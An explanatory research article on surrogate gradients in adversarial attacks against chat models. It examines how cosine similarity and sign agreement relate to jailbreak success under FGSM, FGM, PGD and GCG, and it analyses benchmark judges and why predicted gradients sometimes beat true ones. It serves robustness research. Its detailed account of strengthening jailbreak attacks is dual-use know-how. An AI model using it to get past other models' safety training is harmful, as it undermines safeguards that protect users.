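# Cosine similarity between surrogate and true gradients as a predictor of adversarial attack success on language models

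## What is a surrogate gradient, and why compare it with the true one?

A surrogate gradient is a vector that an attacker uses in place of a neural network's true gradient, which is the exact derivative of the attack's objective with respect to the model's input. Computing the true gradient requires full access to the model and a backward pass through it, which takes time and memory, so researchers have devised several substitutes. They commonly judge a substitute by its cosine similarity to the true gradient, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It is less certain whether cosine similarity also predicts how often an attack works. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), by Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues at Spotify, provides the main evidence on language models and reports only a noisy relationship between cosine similarity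 and attack success on the chat model Llama-2-7B.

### Adversarial attacks and the input gradient

An adversarial attack alters a model's input so that the model produces an output its developers tried to prevent. Against a chat model, the usual aim is a jailbreak, in which the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The model receives the text of the request, called the prompt, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers called an embedding. Many layers of arithmetic then turn these numbers into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

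An attacker can't take the gradient of whether the model complied, so they choose a stand-in, called the attack's score, which is a number computed from a single run of the model. The score can be, for example, the logit of a target token or the loss on a target opening of the reply, which measures how improbable the first few words of a compliant answer are under the model. Ciosek and colleagues use a logit when they perturb embeddings and a loss when they replace tokens.

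Write x for all the prompt's embeddings laid end to end, t for the target and S(x, t) for the score. The true gradient is then

g = ∇ₓ S(x, t),

with one coordinate for every number in x. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers per token, so a prompt of 20 tokens has a gradient of 81,920 coordinates. Each coordinate gives the rate at which the score rises as that one number increases. A forward pass computes the score, and a backward pass then applies the chain rule from the output back to the input.

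The simplest attack that uses g is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

Every coordinate moves by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this rule by treating the objective as linear around x and limiting how much any one coordinate could change. With ε = 0.25, it raised a simple handwritten-digit classifier's error rate to 99.9%. Their version increases the loss on the correct label, whereas attacks on language models usually aim for a chosen output. If the score is a loss that the attacker wants to lower, the plus sign becomes a minus, as in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). That paper also notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather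 than optimal.

The fast gradient method (FGM) steps along the gradient itself and fixes the Euclidean length of the whole step:

x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

A coordinate whose derivative is ten times larger now moves ten times as far, whereas FGSM moves every coordinate the same distance. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this rule as "Fast Gradient L2".

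Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with several smaller ones:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ)).

Here gₖ is the gradient at the current point xₖ, α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the allowed region around the original input back into it. PGD-5 takes five such steps, so it needs five gradients. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points near the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became a standard test of robustness.

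Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a suffix to the prompt and uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for individual suffix tokens. It then runs the model forward on a sample of them and keeps the replacement with the lowest measured loss.

GCG is a token-level attack, so its result is a string that anyone could paste into a chat window. FGSM, FGM and PGD, when applied to a language model's embeddings, are embedding-level attacks. They produce vectors that generally match no token in the vocabulary, so only someone who runs the model and can write to its input layer can use them. Ciosek and colleagues concede that their own embedding perturbations are "not directly deployable token attacks". Such attacks are mainly used to evaluate robustness, by testing how small a change to the input can break a refusal, and to train more robust models.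 *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) perturbed word embeddings for training, and *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) did the same with an FGM-style step.

### Where surrogate gradients come from

Any of these update rules still runs if another vector ĝ takes the place of g. Researchers obtain such vectors in four ways.

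One way to get a surrogate gradient is to predict it from a hidden state, the list of numbers that an intermediate layer computes for each token. The gradient prediction method (GPR) of Ciosek and colleagues first runs ordinary backward passes on a set of training prompts and records the hidden states and true gradients. It then uses linear regression to fit a map from the hidden states to the gradients. During an attack, the forward pass stops at the chosen layer and the map computes the surrogate gradient ĝ, so no backward pass is needed. The method is meant to speed up producing adversarial examples in bulk. The map is fitted to one model, layer, objective and kind of prompt, and changing any of these may require a new fit.

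An attacker who can run a model but cannot differentiate it can estimate the gradient from queries. The attacker nudges the input in a random direction, notes how much the score changes, and combines many such measurements into an estimate. Natural evolution strategies (NES) is one such method. Ciosek and colleagues say this usually takes hundreds to thousands of forward passes per example, so the benefit is access to a gradient rather than speed. The approach can also save memory, because a backward pass normally needs the stored intermediate results of every layer and a forward pass does not.

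The third source is a backward pass that the attacker has deliberately changed. Skip-gradient GCG, for example, gives less weight to some of the internal paths along which derivatives travel. The attacker could use the true gradient but hopes the altered one will improve the search. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) places this variant among those that aim to improve both efficiency and success rate. The variant makes it harder to treat closeness to the true gradient as the measure of quality, since its designers moved away from that gradient on purpose.

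Finally, the gradient may come from another model. When the target is closed, an attacker can compute exact gradients on an open model and hope the resulting attack also works on the target. This is called a transfer attack. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, ran GCG on the open model Vicuna and tried the resulting suffixes on two closed OpenAI models. The attack succeeded on 80% of test requests on Vicuna, 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4.

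### Cosine similarity and sign agreement

The cosine similarity of a true gradient g and a surrogate ĝ is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(g, ĝ) = (g · ĝ) / (‖g‖₂ ‖ĝ‖₂).

Multiplying ĝ by any positive number leaves the value unchanged, so it compares direction alone. Sign agreement is cruder. For vectors of d coordinates,

sign agreement = (number of coordinates i with sign(ĝᵢ) = sign(gᵢ)) / d.

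Cosine similarity and sign agreement can rank the same surrogates in opposite orders. Suppose the true gradient is (4, 1, 1). The surrogate (4, −1, −1) has a dot product of 14 with it, and both vectors have length √18, so the cosine is 14/18, or about 0.78, but only one of the three signs matches. For the surrogate (1, 4, 4), the dot product is 12 and the lengths are √18 and √33, so the cosine is only about 0.49, but all three signs match. An attacker using FGSM would take the same step with the second surrogate as with the true gradient, but would move two coordinates in the wrong direction with the first.

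Three coordinates are too few to show what counts as a high cosine. Two random directions in 81,920 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few thousandths of zero and agree on about 50% of signs. A cosine of 0.4 is therefore very far from chance, even though the vectors are about 66 degrees apart.

Both measures are direct and take little compute. A researcher developing a surrogate can compute them on a few dozen prompts without generating text or judging whether a reply was harmful. They require the true gradient, so they only work on models the researcher can differentiate. An attacker who uses a surrogate because they lack access to the target model can't check the surrogate this way on that model.

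### From gradient to verdict

What people usually want to know about an attack is its success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the attacked model gives the response the attacker wanted, as decided by a judge. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it for a given behaviour y as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where the xᵢ are N attack prompts, f(xᵢ) is the text the model generates, and the classifier c returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The choice of prompts matters too. In their embedding-level experiments Ciosek and colleagues leave out every prompt on which the unperturbed model already complied, which reduces 320 test prompts to 294 for one model and 280 for another.

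The gradient determines a step, the step changes the score, the score influences the generated text, and a judge's rulings on the text produce this percentage. Cosine similarity and sign agreement cover only the first of these stages, and the later ones can also affect the result considerably.

How much an attack step improves the score depends on more than the angle between the surrogate and true gradients. The rule that turns a gradient into a step may discard most of the gradient's content, as FGSM does by ignoring the magnitude of every component. The step also has a finite size, while the gradient gives the score's slope only at the starting point. Mądry and colleagues even found successful perturbations of images that had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image. Judged by that gradient alone, these perturbations should have made the attack worse.

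A better score may not change the text, either. Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so raising the target's logit doesn't change which token is chosen until it exceeds every other token's. A model may also begin a reply agreeably and then refuse, or refuse and then comply. Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate judges on replies of the second kind. They also found that the length of the reply alone could shift the ASR by up to 30% when the judge only looked for set phrases. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, while Chao and colleagues generate 150 by default.

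Ciosek and colleagues ran their attacks on two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. HarmBench contains 510 behaviours, 400 of which involve only text. To judge whether an attack succeeded, it uses a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained to check whether the attacked model exhibited the requested behaviour or clearly tried to. Malicious code that does not run still counts as a success, because the benchmark is meant to test a model's safeguards, not its competence. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, a separate program checks whether the response contains the protected text.

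JailbreakBench has 100 behaviours. Its judge, Llama-3-70B with a purpose-written prompt, classifies whether a reply fulfils the stated harmful goal. Chao and colleagues chose this judge after comparing six candidates with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 examples. Its labels matched the majority vote 90.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for HarmBench's judge, which wrongly flagged many harmless examples, and 56.0% for a search for refusal phrases.

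Differences of this size directly affect the ASR. Tan and colleagues at Hydrox AI attacked a small Qwen model with GCG and measured an ASR of 93.3% when they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the replies. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on the same replies. Of 520 replies from Llama-3 under GCG, HarmBench's judge counted 1.9% as successes, OpenAI's moderation classifier 7.7%, and a human annotator (the paper's first author, working alone) 5.0%. The two automated judges also disagreed about whether Llama-2 or Llama-3 was easier to attack, although the gap that HarmBench's judge found was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

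In their token-level experiments, Ciosek and colleagues score each benchmark with a different judge. If a surrogate gradient appears to do better on one benchmark than on the other, part of the difference may be due to the judges, and comparing gradients would not reveal this.

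## What does cosine similarity predict about a single attack step?

Cosine similarity predicts how much one step along a surrogate gradient improves the attack's score, but only if the step keeps the gradient's exact direction and is small enough for the score to change almost linearly. An FGM step keeps that direction, but an FGSM step uses only the sign of each coordinate, so its effect depends on how much of the true gradient lies in coordinates whose sign the surrogate gets right. The improvement alone doesn't determine whether the attack succeeds, because some prompts need a much larger improvement than others.

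### The first-order gain

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score S and adds a perturbation δ to the input x. If the score were exactly linear around x, it would change by

S(x + δ) − S(x) = g · δ.

This dot product is the first-order gain. If the score is a loss that the attacker wants to lower, the same formulas hold with the signs reversed.

With a surrogate ĝ, an FGM step is δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂. Its first-order gain is

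FGM gain = ε · (g · ĝ) / ‖ĝ‖₂ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos(g, ĝ).

A step along a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.4 therefore achieves 40% of the gain from a step of the same length along the true gradient. The true gradient for a given prompt is the same for every surrogate, so the surrogate with the highest cosine also has the highest first-order gain under FGM.

An FGSM step is δ = ε · sign(ĝ). A coordinate with the right sign adds ε|gᵢ| to the score, and a coordinate with the wrong sign subtracts the same amount. The gain is

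FGSM gain = ε · (Σ |gᵢ| − 2 · Σ_wrong |gᵢ|),

where the second sum runs only over the coordinates with the wrong sign. The factor of two is there because a wrong sign costs the attacker the increase they would have had and also causes a decrease of equal size. The cosine between g and ĝ doesn't appear anywhere in this formula. The same expression occurs in work on training neural networks: Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, studied an optimiser that moves each weight by a fixed amount according to the sign of a noisy gradient, and they split its progress per step into these two sums plus a term for curvature.

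The formula is easier to read as a percentage. Let W be the weighted sign agreement, meaning the share of the total Σ |gᵢ| that lies in coordinates with the right sign. Then

FGSM gain = ε · (2W − 1) · Σ |gᵢ|.

At W = 100% the surrogate does as well as the true gradient, at 50% the step leaves the score unchanged, and below 50% it moves the score the wrong way. Ordinary sign agreement weights every coordinate equally, however small its derivative.

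One expression covers both attacks if the cosine is taken between the true gradient and the step itself:

gain = ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ · cos(g, δ).

For FGM, δ points in the same direction as ĝ, so the relevant value is the usual cosine, cos(g, ĝ). For FGSM, δ points along sign(ĝ), so the relevant value is cos(g, sign(ĝ)), which takes one extra operation to compute from g and ĝ. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compares the input gradients of two models to study attacks that carry over from one to the other, and its definition of gradient alignment also changes slightly with the kind of perturbation.

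The length of δ differs between the attacks too. An FGM step has Euclidean length ε, while an FGSM step in d dimensions has length ε√d. A 20-token prompt on Llama-2-7B has 81,920 coordinates, so √d is about 286. Ciosek and colleagues tried ε from 0.001 to 0.02 for FGSM and from 0.25 to 5 for FGM. On such a prompt, the FGSM steps would have Euclidean lengths from about 0.29 to 5.7, nearly the same range as the FGM steps.

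Even with the true gradient g, an FGSM step usually points in a different direction from g. The cosine between g and sign(g) is Σ |gᵢ| / (√d · ‖g‖₂), which equals 1 only if all the derivatives have the same magnitude. Bernstein and colleagues use the square of this ratio to measure a vector's density, which falls to 1/d when only one derivative is nonzero. FGSM uses the sign because it limits the change to each coordinate separately, and under that limit the sign step gives the largest possible first-order gain. If the derivatives have average magnitude m, this gain is ε · m · d. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that it therefore grows with the number of dimensions, so tiny changes to many coordinates can add up to a large change in the score.

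### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and don't come from an experiment. Let the true gradient have ten coordinates, one large and nine small:

g = (10, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

Surrogate A is 10 followed by nine −1s. Surrogate B is ten 1s. Surrogate C is −1 followed by nine 1s.

| Vector used for the step | Cosine with g | Sign agreement | Weighted sign agreement | FGSM gain | FGM gain |
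|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 19ε | 10.4ε |
| Surrogate A | 0.83 | 10% | 53% | 1ε | 8.7ε |
| Surrogate B | 0.58 | 100% | 100% | 19ε | 6.0ε |
| Surrogate C | −0.03 | 90% | 47% | −1ε | −0.3ε |

A has a much higher cosine than B because it reproduces the large coordinate exactly, and that coordinate contributes 100 of the 109 in g's squared length. A also gains more under FGM, 8.7ε against 6.0ε for B. Under FGSM the order reverses. FGSM moves every coordinate by the same amount, so A gains 10ε from the large coordinate but loses 9ε on the nine small ones, for a net gain of ε. B gains 19ε, as much as the true gradient. B's cosine is only 0.58 because it lacks information about magnitudes, which FGSM discards.

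Ranking A and B by their cosine with the step actually taken gives the correct order for both attacks. For FGSM the cosine is 0.03 with A and 0.58 with B, and for FGM it is 0.83 with A and 0.58 with B. The gains are comparable only within a column, because at the same ε the FGSM step is about 3.2 times as long as the FGM step.

A high cosine doesn't even guarantee that an FGSM step has a positive gain. If g had eleven small coordinates instead of nine, and A had the wrong sign on all of them, the cosine would still be 0.80, but the FGSM gain would be 10ε − 11ε = −ε.

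A surrogate can also have a cosine near zero and still produce a nearly optimal FGSM step. If the true gradient is one hundred 1s and the surrogate matches it everywhere except the first coordinate, where it has −100, the cosine is about −0.001. That is about what a random vector would give, yet FGSM still gets 98% of the best possible gain. Bernstein and colleagues tested a similar idea on a toy training problem, adding noise with a standard deviation of 100 to one of 100 gradient coordinates and tuning the step size separately for each method. The sign-based optimiser converged faster than ordinary gradient descent, whose steps include the noisy coordinate at its full magnitude.

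These cases depend on errors that fall mainly on the large coordinates or mainly on the small ones. If the errors are unrelated to coordinate size, cosine similarity predicts the FGSM gain well too. A simple model treats each pair (gᵢ, ĝᵢ) as a draw from a two-dimensional normal distribution with mean zero and correlation ρ. With many coordinates, the cosine is then close to ρ, and the FGSM gain is close to ρ times the gain from the true gradient. At ρ = 0.4, the surrogate gets about 63% of the signs right, or 70% when weighted by magnitude, and achieves 40% of the full gain under both FGSM and FGM. How well cosine similarity predicts FGSM gain therefore depends on how the surrogate's errors are distributed, which can't be determined from the cosine alone.

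### Counting signs and weighting them

Ordinary sign agreement is not a safe replacement for cosine similarity, as surrogate C shows. Nine of C's ten signs are correct, but the wrong one belongs to a coordinate that outweighs the other nine together, so an FGSM step lowers the score. Surrogate A has nine wrong signs, yet its step still raises the score slightly. If C's first coordinate were −0.1 rather than −1, its cosine would rise to 0.26 while its FGSM step stayed the same, so both common measures would look encouraging even though the step lowers the score.

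Work on attacks without gradient access sometimes treats the two kinds of agreement as interchangeable. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) try to recover only the signs of an image classifier's gradient. They describe the task as minimising the number of wrong signs "or equivalently" maximising the slope of the loss along the chosen sign vector, because sign(g) is best by both standards. They are right about the optimum, but an imperfect sign vector can be better by one standard and worse by the other, as A and C are.

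Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's attack, SignHunter, avoids the difficulty in practice because it never counts signs. It flips a block of signs, runs the model, and keeps the flip only if the loss improves. It then repeats this with smaller and smaller blocks. A coordinate with a large derivative affects the measured loss more, so it has more influence on whether the flip stays. They describe this as majority voting weighted by gradient magnitude.

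The method also relies on the fact that an attacker can estimate the first-order gain without knowing g or the step's cosine. If the step is small, the difference in score between the original and the perturbed input is close to g · δ, and an attacker who can only query the model can measure this difference with two forward passes.

How much weighting matters depends on how unequal the derivatives are. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that most coordinates of their image classifiers' gradients had similar magnitudes, and so similar weight. The largest coordinates still mattered more than their number suggests. On 1,000 images from each of three datasets, getting the signs of the top 30% of coordinates right was enough to cause misclassification about 70% of the time. If derivatives followed a normal distribution, the top 30% would hold about 58% of the total magnitude. With random signs on the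 rest, ordinary agreement would be 65% and weighted agreement 79%.

Bernstein and colleagues give a reason to expect errors to fall on small coordinates. They prove that if an estimate is correct on average and has noise of standard deviation σᵢ in coordinate i, the chance of a wrong sign is at most σᵢ / |gᵢ|. If the noise is about equally strong everywhere, large derivatives rarely get the wrong sign, and ordinary agreement is lower than weighted agreement. The bound applies to gradients averaged from random samples. A map fitted by regression, such as the one in gradient prediction, can be wrong in the same direction every time, and the bound does not cover such errors. Attack results are needed to show whether sign agreement is the better guide in practice.

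### Why a larger gain need not mean a success

An attack either succeeds on a prompt or fails, while the gain is a continuous quantity. In between lies the prompt's margin, the amount by which the score must rise before the model gives the response the attacker wants. If success depends on the score alone, a prompt falls when

gain > margin.

This rule is exact for logistic regression, a case Goodfellow and colleagues analysed. Logistic regression classifies an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its coordinates. This score is linear, so the first-order gain is the true gain. An FGSM step shifts the sum by ε times the total magnitude of the weights, and the label flips when the shift exceeds the sum's distance from zero. Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25 the error rate rose to 99%, so the shift exceeded this distance for nearly every image.

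For FGM, the rule becomes ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos(g, ĝ) > margin. Cosine similarity is only one of four quantities in it. Consider two prompts, again with invented numbers, where ε = 0.1 and the margin is 1:

- On the first prompt the true gradient has length 50 and the surrogate's cosine is 0.3. The gain is 0.1 × 50 × 0.3 = 1.5, so the attack succeeds.
- On the second prompt the true gradient has length 10 and the surrogate's cosine is 0.8. The gain is 0.1 × 10 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the attack fails.

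A better surrogate wouldn't help with the second prompt, because even a step along the true gradient would gain exactly 1.0, which equals the margin but doesn't exceed it. An attack on the first prompt would succeed with any surrogate whose cosine is above 0.2.

Every prompt has such a minimum cosine, equal to its margin divided by ε · ‖g‖₂. The attack success rate is the share of prompts on which the surrogate's cosine is above the minimum, so the average cosine alone can't determine it. Suppose four prompts out of ten need a cosine above 0.2 and the other six need one above 0.9. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.3 on every prompt has a success rate of 40%, and so does a surrogate with a cosine of 0.8, because no prompt's minimum lies between those values. When many prompts have similar minimums, a small change in cosine can produce a large change in success rate. For FGSM, the corresponding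 minimum applies to weighted sign agreement and equals ½ · (1 + margin / (ε · Σ |gᵢ|)).

Gradient length can't replace cosine similarity as a predictor either. Multiplying a model's score by ten makes its gradient ten times longer, but it also makes every margin ten times larger, so the same attacks succeed. The ratio of margin to gradient length is more informative because it gives the length of the shortest step that would succeed if the score were linear. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* treats the size of the input gradient as a separate factor in vulnerability and reports that stronger regularisation, which favours smoother functions, tends to reduce gradient size. It also warns against comparing gradient sizes across learning algorithms.

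The margin is harder to determine in language models because the logits of rival tokens also change. If the score is the target token's logit, a step that raises it by 2 and a refusal token's logit by 3 has a positive gain, but the target falls further behind the refusal token. The gradient of the difference between the two logits would reflect their relative change more closely, but only for one token of the reply, while the judge evaluates the whole reply.

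### Averaging over tokens

A researcher can compute the cosine for a prompt with many tokens by treating all the embeddings as one long vector, as the gain formulas do, or by computing a cosine for each token and averaging the results. The two methods can give very different values because the average counts every token equally, while the gain depends mostly on the tokens with long gradients.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens whose true gradients have lengths 9 and 1, and the surrogate gradient has length 1 on each token. The surrogate gradient is perpendicular to the true gradient on the first token (cosine 0) and aligned with it on the second (cosine 1), so the mean per-token cosine is 0.5. For the whole prompt, the dot product is 9 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and the true and surrogate gradients have lengths √82 and √2, so the cosine is 1 / (√82 × √2), or about 0.08.

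If the surrogate gradient were instead right for the first token and wrong for the second, the mean per-token cosine would again be 0.5, but the whole-prompt cosine would be 0.70. An FGM step over the whole prompt would gain 6.4ε rather than 0.7ε, nine times as much.

To train the linear map that predicts gradients, Ciosek and colleagues rescale the true gradient at each token to length 1 and treat each token position as one training example. The map learns the direction of each token's gradient but not its length relative to the others. They justify the rescaling by noting that the attack uses only the gradient's signs. This is true of FGSM, and multiplying a token's gradient by a positive number doesn't change its signs. But they also run FGM with predicted gradients, and an FGM step over the whole prompt depends on the relative lengths. In the two-token example, a surrogate that predicted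 both directions perfectly, but gave both vectors length 1, would reach a whole-prompt cosine of only 0.78. A fitted map doesn't return vectors of exactly length 1, so the drop in cosine on a real prompt could be larger or smaller.

The problem also affects FGSM, because errors on tokens with long gradients weaken the attack step more under either rule. Fitting a predictor to unit-length targets does not push it to be more accurate on those tokens. Ciosek and colleagues say their reported cosines compare each prediction with its exact gradient, which could mean either a per-token average or a single value for the whole prompt.

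### When the linear estimate breaks down

All the formulas so far assume that the score changes linearly over the whole step. The next term in the expansion corrects for curvature. Write u for the direction of the step, ε for its Euclidean length and κ for the second derivative of the score along u. Then

gain ≈ ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos(g, u) + ½ · ε² · κ.

If κ is negative, the score rises more slowly than the linear estimate predicts and may eventually fall. If κ is positive, the score rises faster than predicted. The linear estimate is reliable as long as ε · |κ| is small compared with 2 · ‖g‖₂ · cos(g, u).

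The curvature term grows with the square of the step length, while the first-order gain grows in proportion to it, so doubling the step doubles the relative error of the linear estimate. The largest steps that Ciosek and colleagues tried were twenty times the smallest, so an estimate that holds for the smallest may fail for the largest. They chose the step size by measuring successful attacks per second at each setting.

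Negative curvature cancels the gain from a low-cosine surrogate at a smaller step size than it does for a high-cosine one. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the gradient has length 10, the step has length 0.1 and the curvature is −100, which makes the curvature term −0.5. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.8 has a first-order gain of 0.8 and an actual gain of 0.3. With a cosine of 0.4, the first-order gain is 0.4 and the actual gain is −0.1. Judged by cosine similarity alone, the second surrogate should do half as well as the first, but its step lowers the score. With half the step length, the second surrogate would gain about 0.08.

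For FGSM, Bernstein and colleagues bound the curvature term by ½ · ε² · Σ Lᵢ, where Lᵢ limits how sharply the function can bend along coordinate i. Every coordinate adds to this sum, even if its derivative is small. They warn that a sign step can do badly when the gradient is concentrated in fewer coordinates than the curvature, because the step then moves many coordinates along which the function bends sharply but little is gained.

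Researchers disagree about how linear neural networks are along the path of an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence that networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks made of many linear pieces. An image and its FGSM version generally lay on different pieces, and the straight line between them crossed significantly more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The number of pieces crossed doesn't show how wrong the first-order gain is, since the slope may change only slightly from one piece to the next. But it does mean that testing linearity along random directions can overestimate how linear the network is in the attack direction.

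In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a rough preprint that still contains drafting notes, Gomes (2022) compared the logit predicted by the gradient with the actual logit after a perturbation, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Doubling the perturbation from 8/255 to 16/255 per pixel made the average relative error about 15 times as large for a normally trained network, but only about a third larger for a network trained to resist PGD attacks at 8/255. A few logits near zero can inflate this average, because the relative error divides by the actual logit, but the contrast suggests that the training method strongly affects how reliable the linear estimate is.

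The estimate can fail badly even when the surrogate is the true gradient and the cosine is exactly 1. Gomes trained one network in the preprint on FGSM examples with perturbations of 16/255. An FGSM attack at 8/255 raised its accuracy on test images from 71% to 77%, while a PGD attack of the same size reduced it to 0%. The network also had the longest input gradients of all those tested, which by the first-order formula should have made it easy to attack. Along the gradient, the loss of networks like this one rose sharply very close to the image and then fell again, so a full-length step overshot the peak.

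## How can a less accurate gradient attack better than the true one?

The true gradient is the best direction only for a vanishingly small step, and only for raising the score the attacker chose. Real attack steps are larger, and the judge evaluates the generated text, not the score. A surrogate gradient can therefore succeed on more prompts than the true gradient even when the cosine similarity between them is low. Ciosek and colleagues observed this with predicted gradients. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) deliberately altered the backward pass in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* and raised the success rate of GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 38% to 68%.

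### What the true gradient guarantees

If the score were linear, a step along the true gradient would raise it more than any other step of the same Euclidean length. If success also depended only on the score, FGM with the true gradient would succeed on every prompt where FGM with a surrogate succeeds. When a surrogate succeeds more often, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong.

Ciosek and colleagues ran FGM against Qwen2.5-3B on HarmBench. The attack succeeded on 6.1% of prompts with the true gradient, 12.6% with a predictor trained on HarmBench, and 20.7% with a predictor trained on JailbreakBench. The JailbreakBench predictor did best even though its cosine similarity to the true gradient was lower than the HarmBench predictor's (0.33 against 0.39). The 95% intervals for the true gradient (3.4% to 9.2%) and the JailbreakBench predictor (16.3% to 25.5%) do not overlap, so the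 choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the difference.

All three attacks used a step length of 0.25, the smallest the researchers tried for FGM. They chose their settings by how well the predicted gradient performed, so the true gradient might do better at another length. That would make the comparison less fair, but it wouldn't explain why the predicted gradient works better at this length.

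The result also depends on the attack rule. On JailbreakBench, FGM attacks succeeded on 22% of prompts with the predicted gradient and 8% with the true one, whereas FGSM attacks succeeded on 4% with the predicted gradient and 22% with the true one. Each test used 50 prompts, so the gaps are seven and nine prompts. Ciosek and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity and sign agreement should be considered together with attack results. The four explanations below are hypotheses that they did not test.

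### Averaging the gradient over the step

For any smooth score, the actual gain from a step δ is

S(x + δ) − S(x) = ḡ · δ,

where ḡ is the average of the true gradient along the straight line from x to x + δ. For a finite step, the cosine that matters is therefore the one with ḡ, which can differ considerably from the gradient g at the starting point.

In an invented example, an attacker tries to raise the score S = 3a − 3a² + b, starting from a = b = 0. The true gradient there is (3, 1), and a surrogate that points along (0, 1) has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it. A step of length 0.1 raises the score by 0.29 along the true gradient and by 0.10 along the surrogate. A step of length 1 raises it by 0.46 along the true gradient and by 1.00 along the surrogate, because the true gradient mostly increases a, which lowers the score once a passes 0.5.

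The way Ciosek and colleagues train a predictor may bring it closer to ḡ than the true gradient is. They record gradients at each training prompt and again after each of 20 FGSM steps away from it, and in this experiment they weight all these samples equally. A single linear map can't reproduce all the local variation in the samples, so it tends to smooth that variation out.

Two details suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The attack used the smallest step length, at which the linear estimate should be most accurate. Both predictors also had the same number of extra steps in their training, so smoothing alone doesn't explain why the one trained on JailbreakBench did better.

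To test whether smoothing is the cause, a researcher could average the true gradient at ten points along the step and run FGM along the average. If so, this attack should also beat the true gradient at the starting point, and the surrogate should have a higher cosine similarity with the average than with g.

### Spreading the step over more tokens

An FGM step over a whole prompt moves each token in proportion to the length of its gradient. Suppose one of twenty tokens has a gradient of length 10 and the rest have gradients of length 1. A step of length ε moves the first token by 0.92ε and each of the others by 0.09ε. A surrogate with the right direction at every token, but equal lengths, would move each of the twenty tokens by 0.22ε.

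The even step has the lower first-order gain, 6.5ε against 10.9ε. It can still work better if the other step moves the first token so far that its gradient no longer predicts the effect well, or if the model stops refusing only when many tokens change a little.

The predictor learns from unit-length gradients, so it may spread the step more evenly across tokens than the true gradient does. The difference between FGM and FGSM fits this hypothesis well. FGSM spreads the step evenly whichever gradient it uses, so a surrogate gains no advantage from doing so, and the true gradient did outperform the surrogate under FGSM. The true gradient also succeeded more often with FGSM than with FGM on HarmBench for all three models: 12.6% against 9.7% on Qwen3-4B, 24.5% against 6.1% on Qwen2.5-3B, and 18.6% against 10.0% on Llama-2-7B. However, FGM and FGSM may also differ in step length, and FGSM evens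 out the coordinates within each token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the step across tokens.

Both predictors learned from unit-length gradients, so an even spread of gradient length across tokens doesn't explain the gap between them. The lengths of their predicted gradients might still vary differently from token to token, but the published results don't include those lengths.

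A researcher could easily test this hypothesis by rescaling the true gradient to length 1 at every token and running FGM again. If the success rate rose from 6.1% to near the predictors' rates, the way the step is spread across tokens would explain most of the reversal. Rescaling the predicted gradient to the true gradient's length at each token should then lower its success rate.

### A direction that many prompts share

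The predictor computes the surrogate gradient at a token as

ĝ = A h + b,

where h is the token's hidden state after standardisation, which gives each feature an average of zero over the training samples. The constant b is therefore close to the average of the unit-length gradients in the training set. Every predicted gradient contains this same vector, plus a correction that depends on the token.

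Steering also involves adding a fixed vector, which shifts a model's hidden states along a chosen direction to change its behaviour. Li and colleagues mention concurrent work that jailbreaks models using a direction found by comparing the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Ciosek and colleagues distinguish their method from steering because it uses hidden states to predict a gradient and does not modify them. But their method also perturbs the embeddings, which could have a similar effect.

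A shared direction could beat the true gradient if part of each prompt's gradient raises the target's score without making a refusal less likely. Averaging over many prompts would cancel much of that part. The cosine with the true gradient would fall, but the attack would lose little that helps it, and more of a fixed-length step would go in the useful direction.

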